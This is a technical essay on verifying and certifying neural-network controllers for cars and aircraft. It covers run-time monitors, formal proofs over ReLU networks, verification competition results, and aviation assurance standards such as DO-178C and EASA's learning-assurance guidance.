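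The plant model has to be correct. If the motor responds to a command of −4.8 with a true velocity 10 per cent higher, the car ends up at −0.56. Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor can tolerate such errors, but only up to a bound that somebody has to state and justify. They say no guarantee is possible if the real system may differ from the model without limit. Könighofer and colleagues also say that a shield can't protect against a danger that its model leaves out.

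The monitor also needs adequate sensing. If the sensor reads 10 when the car is at 9.5, the same velocity takes it to −0.1. An engineer who knows that the error is at most half a metre can subtract that amount from every reading, much as Kobayashi and colleagues propose. Misclassification is harder to bound than measurement error, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vision system that misclassifies an object, which no shield can prevent. If a second neural network turns camera images into positions and speeds, the monitor is only as good as that network, and the safety argument still depends on a learned component even though the proof leaves out the driving network.

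The system must also react in time. If the next decision comes after 2.5 seconds instead of 2, the car is at −2 by then. So T has to cover the whole delay from measurement to movement, including the time the monitor needs. For online model checking, that time varies with the traffic. Sha also requires that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt or delay the simple controller, a related condition that the formulas don't include. One measure in that work is to put the verified part on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

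The guarantee covers only requirements that something bad never happens. A shield can keep a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but it can't easily make the drone arrive. To enforce arrival, it would have to decide when the agent has taken too long, and it might interrupt an agent that was about to arrive by itself. Kobayashi and colleagues get further than most because their fallback is designed to finish the manoeuvre as well as avoid a crash.

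Finally, a safe action has to exist in every state the system can reach. For the toy car, that action is to stand still. If the car were on a slope and always rolled back at 1 m/s or more, it would eventually pass zero, and no monitor could prevent it. On a single-lane highway with the other car ahead, the safe action is to brake, if the car starts from a position the theorem allows. Where no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement if possible. Some controllers have no obvious fallback. Prebet and colleagues give this as one reason to use the monitor formula instead as a specification to prove about the network before deployment.

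## The case for proving the trained network itself against the model

A run-time monitor tests one action at a time, while the car is moving. Engineers who have the network's weights can try to prove beforehand that the network never chooses an action the monitor would reject. The network is a fixed calculation made of multiplications, additions and comparisons. They can reason about that calculation without being able to interpret the weights, just as a mathematician can prove that a long polynomial is always positive without knowing where its coefficients came from.

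If the proof succeeds, the monitor would never reject the network's output, so the car needs no fallback controller. This matters most where a good fallback is hard to build. An aircraft on a collision course can't stop in mid-air, so a fallback for its collision-avoidance system would have to solve much the same problem as the system itself. Even where a simple fallback exists, a failed proof exposes a fault before anyone rides in the car, whereas a run-time check exposes it only when the network proposes something unsafe on the road. The failed proof often also identifies the exact situations in which the fault occurs, and the engineers can retrain the network before the car is used.

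### How a verifier handles a ReLU network

Most verification tools are designed mainly for ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z).

Suppose that the toy car from the previous section has a network with one unit:

v = −max(0, p − 2)

Above 2 m, the car reverses towards the 2 m mark, moving faster the further away it is. At 2 m or less, it stands still. As before, the network's choice is safe if p + T·v > 0, where T is the longest time between decisions. The question is whether this holds for every positive p.

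The unit is either off or on, and in each state the network is a linear formula, so a verifier can split the problem into two cases.

| Case | Velocity | Position after T seconds | With T = 0.5 | With T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 2, unit off | 0 | p | p, always positive | p, always positive |
| p > 2, unit on | 2 − p | p − T(p − 2) | 0.5p + 1, always positive | 4 − p, positive only below 4 |

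Both columns use the same network and differ only in T, the time between decisions. With T = 0.5, the condition holds at every positive position. With T = 2, it fails for all p ≥ 4. This range is the counterexample region, the set of inputs on which the network violates its specification. At 10 m, for example, the network outputs −8 m/s, and two seconds later the car is at −6 m.

Splitting every unit soon becomes impossible, because each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The general problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every network. Practical tools avoid most of the splits by computing bounds.

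If the position can be anywhere from 0 to 10 m and T = 0.5, then p − 2 lies between −2 and 8, the unit's output between 0 and 8, and the velocity between −8 and 0. Combining the smallest position with the fastest reverse speed gives a next position of 0 − 0.5·8 = −4, which would be a crash. The bounds are correct but too loose to rule out this crash, which can't happen because the car reverses at 8 m/s only when it is at 10 m.

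The tool can now divide the range and try again. Up to 2 m, the unit is off and the car stands still. Between 2 and 4 m, the reverse speed is at most 2 m/s, so the car ends at 2 − 1 = 1 m or more. The same calculation gives a final position of at least 1 m for starting positions between 4 and 8 m, and at least 4 m for those between 8 and 10 m. Together, the four pieces prove the property. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds, divides the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats. A tool can divide the range of an input, as here, or treat the two states of a unit as separate cases.

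Better bounds make some divisions unnecessary. Between 0 and 10 m, the graph of max(0, p − 2) never rises above the straight line 0.8p, which joins its two end points. So v is at least −0.8p, and after half a second the car is at p − 0.4p = 0.6p or higher. This proves the property over the whole range in one step, because the line bounds speed in terms of position, while the intervals bound the two separately.

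Results from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, give an idea of how much each technique contributes. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools pass linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (46 per cent), while the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent.

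### From one decision to a whole journey

A proof about a network's inputs and outputs does not by itself prove that the vehicle is safe. The ACAS Xu networks, long the standard test for verifiers, illustrate the gap. The 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers, advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. The benchmark consists of ten properties and 186 problems. When researchers first attempted them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47, so ACAS Xu is now largely obsolete as a test of algorithms.

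Its properties define which advice is acceptable for a given range of inputs, but they don't cover where that advice leads the aircraft. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that several papers "verified" networks of the ACAS X family in this way, but a later analysis found flight paths ending in a near mid-air collision.

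Closed-loop reachability analysis tracks the states the vehicle could reach while the network controls it. It starts with a set of possible initial states and bounds everything the network might output for them. It then computes a set containing every state the plant could be in after one control period, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

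The enclosure has to include every real possibility, so it usually includes some unreal ones too, and these accumulate. Suppose the toy car starts between 6 and 7 m, with a decision every 0.5 seconds. In reality the car closes in on the 2 m mark, and after four decisions it is between 2.25 and 2.32 m. Plain intervals give a different picture:

| Decisions | Actual positions | Positions computed with intervals |
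|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 |
| 1 | 4 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| 2 | 3 to 3.25 | 2 to 4.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 2.63 | 0.88 to 4.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 to 2.32 | −0.25 to 4.25 |

After two seconds the calculation can no longer rule out a crash, even though the car is far from crashing. Real tools use more flexible shapes than intervals and divide the initial set into many small boxes, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it. A result for five seconds also doesn't extend to an hour-long journey.

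A barrier certificate can prove that a system stays safe for unlimited time. It is a function of the state that is negative wherever the system may start, is zero or positive in every unsafe state, and cannot rise from negative to zero while the system runs. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

For the toy car with T = 2, the function p(p − 4) is negative exactly when the car is between 0 and 4 m, and it is a barrier certificate if the car starts there. The network never drives the car forwards, so the car stays below 4 m, and the case split showed that from there it never reaches zero. The controller that fails from 4 m upwards is therefore safe forever if the car starts below 4 m.

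For a complicated system, finding such a function can be harder than checking it. Researchers now often train a second network to serve as the certificate and then verify it. VNN-COMP includes twelve problems of this type, for systems with two to six state variables. Each combines the certificate, the controller and the system dynamics into one large network, so an ordinary verifier can check them together. Three tools settled all twelve in 2026, with six proofs and six refutations.

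A related set of 80 problems concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It uses Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every path of the system and so show that the drone settles down. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and the others proved none. To keep the problems simple enough for the tools, the problems' designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs are therefore about the imitation, and applying them to the drone also requires a bound on how far the two differ.

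### VerSAILLE: using the envelope proof a second time

Engineers who have already proved a control envelope don't need to look for a certificate, because the envelope proof contains an invariant. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer built a method called VerSAILLE on this observation. An engineer first proves the envelope safe in KeYmaera X and derives the monitor formula with ModelPlex, as for a run-time check. A network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies

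invariant ∧ ¬monitor

where the monitor formula applies to the action that the network chooses in that state. If there is no such state, the system is safe for unlimited time.

The verifier checks only single decisions, and induction extends the result to any sequence of them. The vehicle starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. The network then picks an action inside the envelope, and the envelope proof guarantees that every such action preserves the invariant until the next decision, when the same argument applies. For the toy car, the invariant is p > 0 and the monitor formula is p + T·v > 0, so the case split above was already a VerSAILLE proof. With T = 0.5, that proof covers journeys of any length.

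Teuber and colleagues justify the method by describing the network as a hybrid program with identical behavior and showing that, if the search succeeds, this program refines the envelope. This partly answers the objection that refinement fails for networks. Engineers still can't derive a layer of the network from a more abstract layer, but the trained network as a whole can be the last refinement of a model that people wrote and understood.

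The search is harder for a car than for the toy, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and standard network verifiers accepted only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic, to handle nonlinear conditions. Suppose the network's correct behavior depends on whether the gap is at least v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B the braking rate. Mosaic adds cruder linear conditions, for example that a gap of 50²/(2B) is enough for any speed up to 50, and 100²/(2B) for any speed from 50 to 100. It divides the input space into pieces that don't overlap, each with a purely linear problem, and passes them to an ordinary verifier.

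Some of the counterexamples are artefacts of the crude conditions. At a single input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and this pattern stays the same in a region around the input, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula there. Mosaic replaces the network with that formula and uses a general solver to check whether the region contains a violation of the original, curved condition. If it doesn't, Mosaic discards the region. By repeating this, the algorithm lists all counterexample regions and, given enough time, reaches a definite answer for any polynomial condition on a network made of linear pieces.

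Teuber and colleagues implemented this in a tool called NCubeV and tried it on adaptive cruise control, where a car approaches another driving at constant speed. They trained two controllers, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. Each analysis took between 53 and 144 seconds on a laptop processor. The larger controller chose an unsafe action for about 3 per cent of inputs, and simulations confirmed that these choices led to crashes. They then retrained it, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except when the cars were almost touching, at a distance below 0.08. They suggest an emergency brake as a backup for those cases.

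So the proof made the fallback much less important without removing it. The result also shows why a proof suits a workflow with many revisions. A proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over to the next, but the envelope and its proof stay the same, so the engineers only have to repeat the search, which here takes a minute or two. Prebet and colleagues used this approach on the single-lane ABZ networks, and their search also found counterexamples.

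Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with four closed-loop reachability tools from a 2022 competition. NCubeV took 70 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time over the full range of states. The reachability tools only had to cover a region containing 0.009 per cent of those states. One proved safety for a tenth of a second after running for almost twelve minutes, and the other three reached no verdict. Part of NCubeV's advantage comes from human work, since somebody had first proved the envelope by hand and found its invariant. For a plant without such a proof, reachability may be the only option.

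Teuber and colleagues stress that VerSAILLE lets engineers reuse results already proved in control theory. For collision avoidance between aircraft, they adapted a published theorem and applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, in cases where the other aircraft flies level. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each has six layers of 45 units. Two of the eight networks they examined were safe, and each proof took less than 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. Listing all their counterexample regions took three to four and a half hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,426 regions. In one counterexample, the network first advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. In another case study, of an airship steering through turbulent wind, the search found an important failure that testing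 had missed.

These proofs rest on the same kind of assumptions about the plant as a run-time check. The search can include sensor error, in which case the verifier has to show that the action is safe for every reading the sensor might give. The toy network with T = 0.5 passes even if the sensor reads up to 2 m too high. An unmodelled delay is more dangerous. If decisions take 2 seconds instead of the 0.5 seconds assumed in the proof, the network is unsafe from 4 m upwards, and a car without a monitor cannot detect this. Networks are also trained on limited ranges of inputs, so Teuber and colleagues restrict the theorem to journeys that stay within stated ranges. Relying on a proof instead of a fallback therefore makes sense only if something still checks that the car remains in the situation the proof describes.

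### Network size, plant dimension and time

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition grew to eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. Its largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG16.

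Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. For each VGG16 property, a tool has to check whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change the network's answer. A safety proof for a controller has to cover every state in the invariant, which is a much larger set. Architecture also affects difficulty. In one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, each network has fewer than two million parameters, and most of the weights are +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the best one found counterexamples for 36.

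The second competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed-loop systems, which include the plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve benchmarks, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers in each controller and at most twelve state variables in each plant. The results below come from three of the four tools.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
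|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | No verdict | 67 s | 14 min |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | No verdict |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No verdict | No result listed | No verdict |

The cruise-control benchmark is the closest to the highway case. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the ego car has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools take only a few seconds to prove that it does. But the proof covers only one narrow range of starting conditions, with both cars' speeds known to within 0.2, and only the first 50 decisions.

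The quadrotor shows how much the choice of tool matters. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the initial set was a hundred times smaller in each of the six directions in which it has any width. Nobody has solved docking yet, despite its simple plant and small network, because the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft. In another benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a cart, making a decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA was the only tool to verify it, and only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. The enclosure can grow at each of the 500 decisions.

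Sasaki and colleagues used the same benchmarks and hardware as in 2025, and the list of solved problems hardly changed. The progress was mainly in speed; JuliaReach had needed 40 minutes for the double pendulum a year earlier. Verification has advanced much faster for networks alone than for networks connected to a plant, which favours methods like VerSAILLE that reduce the closed loop to a question about the network.

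That reduction is also getting easier. In 2026 VNN-COMP adopted a new specification language that permits nonlinear conditions, whose absence had made Mosaic necessary. One new benchmark is a nonlinear version of adaptive cruise control, with 50 problems and a total time limit of less than two hours. The best tool settled all 50, and two others settled 49. Ladner and colleagues describe only the benchmark's format and results, so it's unclear how closely it matches the problems VerSAILLE generates.

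### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier, which is itself a large program. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool with a late bug gave 955 of these answers. Among the others, NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and the winner 1. NCubeV uses nnenum internally, although Teuber and colleagues used an earlier version.

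These counts probably miss some errors, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation as long as the tool produces an input that demonstrates it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In a benchmark of 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported a proof for every problem, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could have earned the same score. Two other benchmarks address this weakness, one with answers known in advance and one with hidden counterexamples.

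Rounding is a subtler source of error, because many verifiers reason about real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. In the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and found 16 violated, but two other tools each reported 17 violations. So on at least one property, one tool reported a proof and another a counterexample, and neither lost points. Under the scoring rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full credit but doesn't count against another tool's proof. For a controller, a disagreement this small is harmless if the envelope includes a safety margin larger than the rounding error. Without that margin, the engineer can't tell which result to trust. Bohrer and colleagues handled rounding inside the proof for run-time monitors. Network verification mostly lacks an equivalent, though the tool PyRAT accounts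 for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The obvious remedy is for each tool to output a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs are more urgent now that AI systems write verifiers. Two people built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

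### Controllers that see through a camera

So far the network has received a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed, and the specification could refer to them directly. A network that steers by camera receives thousands of pixels. The requirement is still about the vehicle's position, but no formula gives the camera image at a given position, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and whatever else is in view. An engineer therefore needs a model of the camera to write the specification.

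The usual example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. One network generates images of the taxiway and passes them to the controller under test. Together they form a single network with four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the angle to it, and two numbers that stand for all other variation in the scene. A verifier can treat this network like any other. In VNN-COMP, the task is to show that the steering command stays within a band around a simpler, piecewise linear model of the controller. Nine tools settled all 60 problems in 2026.

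A similar benchmark is closer to the highway example. A generator takes a stated distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Each problem limits these five inputs to small ranges, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the stated distance for every combination of inputs in those ranges. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, and the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems.

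The calculations are therefore feasible, at least for small ranges of inputs. The greater difficulty is that the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. Two numbers can't represent every shadow, puddle and worn line on a real taxiway, and if the generator never produces a wet surface, the proof doesn't cover wet surfaces. The engineers would have to show that the generator covers everything the camera might see, but they have only samples of real images to check it against. The generator is a trained plant model, so nobody can read or validate it as a signalling engineer validates an animated B model, and for camera-based control a proof about the network therefore moves the unverified part from the controller to the model of the world.

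### Training networks to be easier to verify

Defenders of this approach reply that its difficulties depend on how people train networks. Ordinary training rewards good behaviour at individual points but does not constrain the network's behaviour between them. Certified and set-based training also feed small sets of inputs through the network and adjust the weights to improve its behaviour over each set. The resulting network tends to have tighter bounds, so a verifier needs fewer splits.

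In the ARCH-COMP navigation benchmark, a robot has to reach its goal within six seconds without hitting an obstacle. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two layers of 64 units. One was trained with a standard method and the other was trained on sets.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 7.6 s |

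For CORA, the change in training was worth a factor of about 180, far more than JuliaReach gained from a year of software improvements.

The drawback is best documented for image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report on networks given certified training against small changes in pixel values. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small images in ten classes.

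| Test images | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, training a network to withstand the larger change instead of the smaller one lowers its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the network still lacks a proof for nearly two thirds of the images. Verification can still be slow after this kind of training. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per property on 5 per cent of 60,000 properties.

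A controller with a handful of inputs is easier to verify than an image classifier, and may lose much less performance in the process. Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller became almost entirely safe after two rounds of retraining. But a network can become easier to verify by driving more cautiously, like the ABZ base agent that slows to a stop on an empty road. The navigation results give verification times but don't compare how quickly or smoothly the two controllers drive, so they don't show how much performance the robot lost in exchange for a faster proof.

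## The case for assurance through data, training records and process standards

For a network that works from camera images, the closest thing to a specification is a large set of images labelled with the correct answers, because no formula defines which pixels make up a runway sign or a car in heavy rain. Many engineers, especially in aviation, therefore base their safety argument on how a team collected those images, trained the network and tested the result, and on records that let an outsider check each step.

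Supporters of this approach point out that certification has never depended on proof alone. Most flight software has no mathematical proof. Authorities approve it largely because its developers followed a disciplined process of reviewing requirements and code, testing, and recording every change. Even a proof starts from assumptions about sensors and surroundings, which only measurement and review can support.

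In an ordinary program, the detailed design turns a general requirement into definite instructions. For a trained component, much of that detail comes from the data. The requirement "recognise vehicles in rain" leaves out what a wet car looks like at dusk, which ten thousand labelled images of wet cars would show. If the images show only dry roads, a reviewer can find the gap without interpreting the model's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) holds that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

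The same kind of evidence can also support a second network that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. Run-time checks and proofs about the driving network assume this estimate is correct.

### What aviation rules require of ordinary software

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. They first assign the software a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. The first two columns below follow Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, and the third gives the structural coverage required in testing.

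| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | Each statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

At levels A to C, developers break the requirements down in two stages. High-level requirements describe what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. In the highway case, a high-level requirement might be to brake whenever the gap is no larger than the safe distance, and the low-level one would give the formula and the units. Each piece of code traces back to a low-level requirement, which traces back to a high-level one. Reviewers follow these links down to find unimplemented requirements and up to find code that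 no requirement calls for.

Structural coverage helps with the second search. Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code ran. If a branch never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there.

DO-331, the supplement for model-based development, applies the same rules to models. A specification model expresses high-level requirements, and a design model expresses low-level requirements or the software architecture. One model can't be both, and developers must build each model from requirements that exist outside it. Engineers may use simulation for part of the verification, and for a design model they also measure which parts their tests exercised. Someone who writes the highway controller as a model can follow these rules from the description to the code.

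A network can't meet the demand for traceability as written. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a new standard for machine learning, explains that training produces the low-level design, which doesn't trace directly to the functions people need. A team could try calling the trained network a design model, since they can simulate it and generate code from it. But a reviewer still couldn't trace a weight of 0.37 to a requirement that explains it.

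A network can satisfy structural coverage too easily. The toy car's network, v = −max(0, p − 2), has a single branch, and tests at p = 1 and p = 3 cover both sides of it. With two seconds between decisions, the car ends up at 1 m in both tests, so both pass and coverage is complete. Yet the network is unsafe at every position from 4 m upwards. A handwritten line with the same formula would get the same coverage, but a reviewer would also compare that line with a low-level requirement. The code of a large network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single image can execute nearly all of it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, count traceability and coverage among the main incompatibilities between machine learning and the existing standards.

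### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes to fill this gap with learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) defines the term as the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a learning process. The resulting component must also meet its requirements, handle inputs that were not in its training data, and remain reliable in adverse conditions.

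Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of progressively larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. At the middle peak, the team tests the trained network before building the version that will run on board. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the company Daedalean, traces the scheme to an earlier joint report by the two. EASA writes for aviation, but the steps are easy to follow for the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead.

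The team begins with the operational domain, the conditions in which the system has to work. It then refines this into a more detailed domain for the network, with a range for each parameter. For the distance network, the parameters might include rainfall and the height of the sun, plus some that matter only to a camera, such as blur from vibration. The network's ranges may be narrower than those of the whole system, for example if the network handles only light rain. The team also has to write requirements for detecting when the network is outside its domain or has received an unfamiliar input.

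The next requirements concern the data's origin, the accuracy of its labels, how much of the domain it covers, and how independent the test images are of the training images. The team must be able to trace every image back to its source and reproduce every operation on it. This serves part of the purpose of tracing code to low-level requirements, but it covers only the steps before training.

To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Six parameters with ten bands each give a million boxes, which few teams could fill. To check later that testing was thorough enough, EASA expects tests to cover only the combinations of bands for each pair of parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,500 combinations. A test set can cover all of these and still have no image that combines low sun, a wet road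 and a dirty lens.

EASA also wants the data to be representative, so that conditions appear about as often as they do in operation. That can conflict with completeness, because some of the most dangerous conditions are rare. The agency also concedes that nobody can list every possible background in images.

The team then divides the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set only to verify the result. In safety-related applications, no test image may appear in the other two sets, and the test images should ideally be real, with synthetic images added where necessary.

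Before training, the team records the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting values and the performance they expect. They then train the network, examine its results on the validation set and adjust the settings until it performs well enough. They must also provide evidence that the process is reproducible. EASA doesn't yet accept networks that continue to learn in service.

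To verify the trained network, the team first measures its performance on the test set and tests it against each requirement. They also vary the training data or the starting values to see how much the outcome depends on them. They test the network on noisy inputs, fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs chosen to fool it. EASA considers formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations. This is already too cautious for small controllers, because Teuber and colleagues proved properties over a controller's whole range of states.

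If the results are poor, the team goes back to the data or the training. EASA warns that this can spoil the test set. Once the team has used its test images to decide what to fix, a good score on the same images is weaker evidence, and the team may need new ones.

EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. One way to get it is from statistical learning theory. If d measures how complex the family of possible networks is (its VC dimension) and n is the number of training examples, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is less than

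√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and its VC dimension is probably higher than that. If d is 13,000, a million examples with δ = 0.01 give a bound of 26 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 1.6 billion examples. EASA admits that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and points to bounds from a large separate test set as an alternative.

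In the second V, engineers turn the trained network into software or hardware for the vehicle. They freeze the weights, remove the parts used only in training, convert the network to the onboard computer's format, and sometimes switch to simpler arithmetic. Any of these changes could alter the outputs, so the team sets a tolerance in advance and compares the converted network with the original. The rest of the coding follows conventional rules such as DO-178C. EASA notes, however, that existing hardware guidance doesn't address the peculiarities of graphics processors.

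The engineers repeat the tests for performance, noise and adverse conditions on the implemented network. Then they connect it to the real sensors and the rest of the system and check the original requirements by ordinary methods. A separate review assesses whether the verification was good enough, for instance whether the test images cover the whole domain.

### The guidance in December 2026

Issue 02 is not a binding rule, and it doesn't cover a controller like the ABZ highway agent. The agent learned from rewards and drives by itself, but Issue 02 deals mainly with learning from labelled examples and covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. EASA also says that it will at first accept no learned components at level A or B, where an equivalent aircraft controller would belong because of the consequences of its failure.

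In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. It took comments until 12 August and still listed the issue as a proposal in early December. EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

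The industry standard, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European standards body, will publish as ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. As of the 2025 draft, the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, up to level C. For reinforcement learning, the committee plans a gap analysis by 30 June 2027, with guidance to follow in a later issue.

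ISO (2024) issued ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers in December 2024. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. According to ISO, manufacturers can use the safety properties it describes to argue that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The specification focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, according to the project record from Serbia's standards institute.

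### A trial certification of a runway sign reader

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, works through the DO-178C objectives for an actual network. The network is part of a hypothetical product that finds and reads airport signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis. The paper covers three uses of the same network. If it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, it needs level D. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it needs level C. If it guides an aircraft without a pilot, it needs level B or A.

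The team attempted level D, using a workflow from *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). The system has to recognise signs less than 75 m away and find at least 95 per cent of them. For the network, the team converted that distance into a sign height of 10 to 30 pixels in an image of 128 by 128 pixels. They also counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements, so a wrong label is a wrong requirement. When the network failed tests, the cause was often an error of this kind, either a shortage of training images for some condition or an imprecise outline of the sign in the synthetic data.

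The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so they used a flight simulator to make 500 images of four airports in varying weather and light. They used 55 per cent of these for training, 15 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing, and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network found more than 99 per cent of the signs in the combined test images.

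DO-178C has eleven development and verification objectives at level D. The study dealt with them as follows.

| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Met, with written requirements and training images |
| Derived requirements reach the safety assessment | Partly met: the team considered them in choosing a level but made no formal safety assessment |
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements and trace to them (two objectives) | Met, because one set of requirements serves as both; peers reviewed the images |
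| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Met by peer review |
| Code complies with high-level requirements | Met by tests on a PC |
| Code is robust | Met by tests with poor light, poor visibility and text that isn't on a sign |
| Tests cover all high-level requirements | Met by peer review |
| Architecture, loading onto the target computer and compatibility with it (three objectives) | Outside the study, as not specific to machine learning |

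Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a team can meet all the objectives for level D. Level D calls for neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, which makes the result less surprising. Its rules let developers test even ordinary software largely from the outside, an approach that also suits a network.

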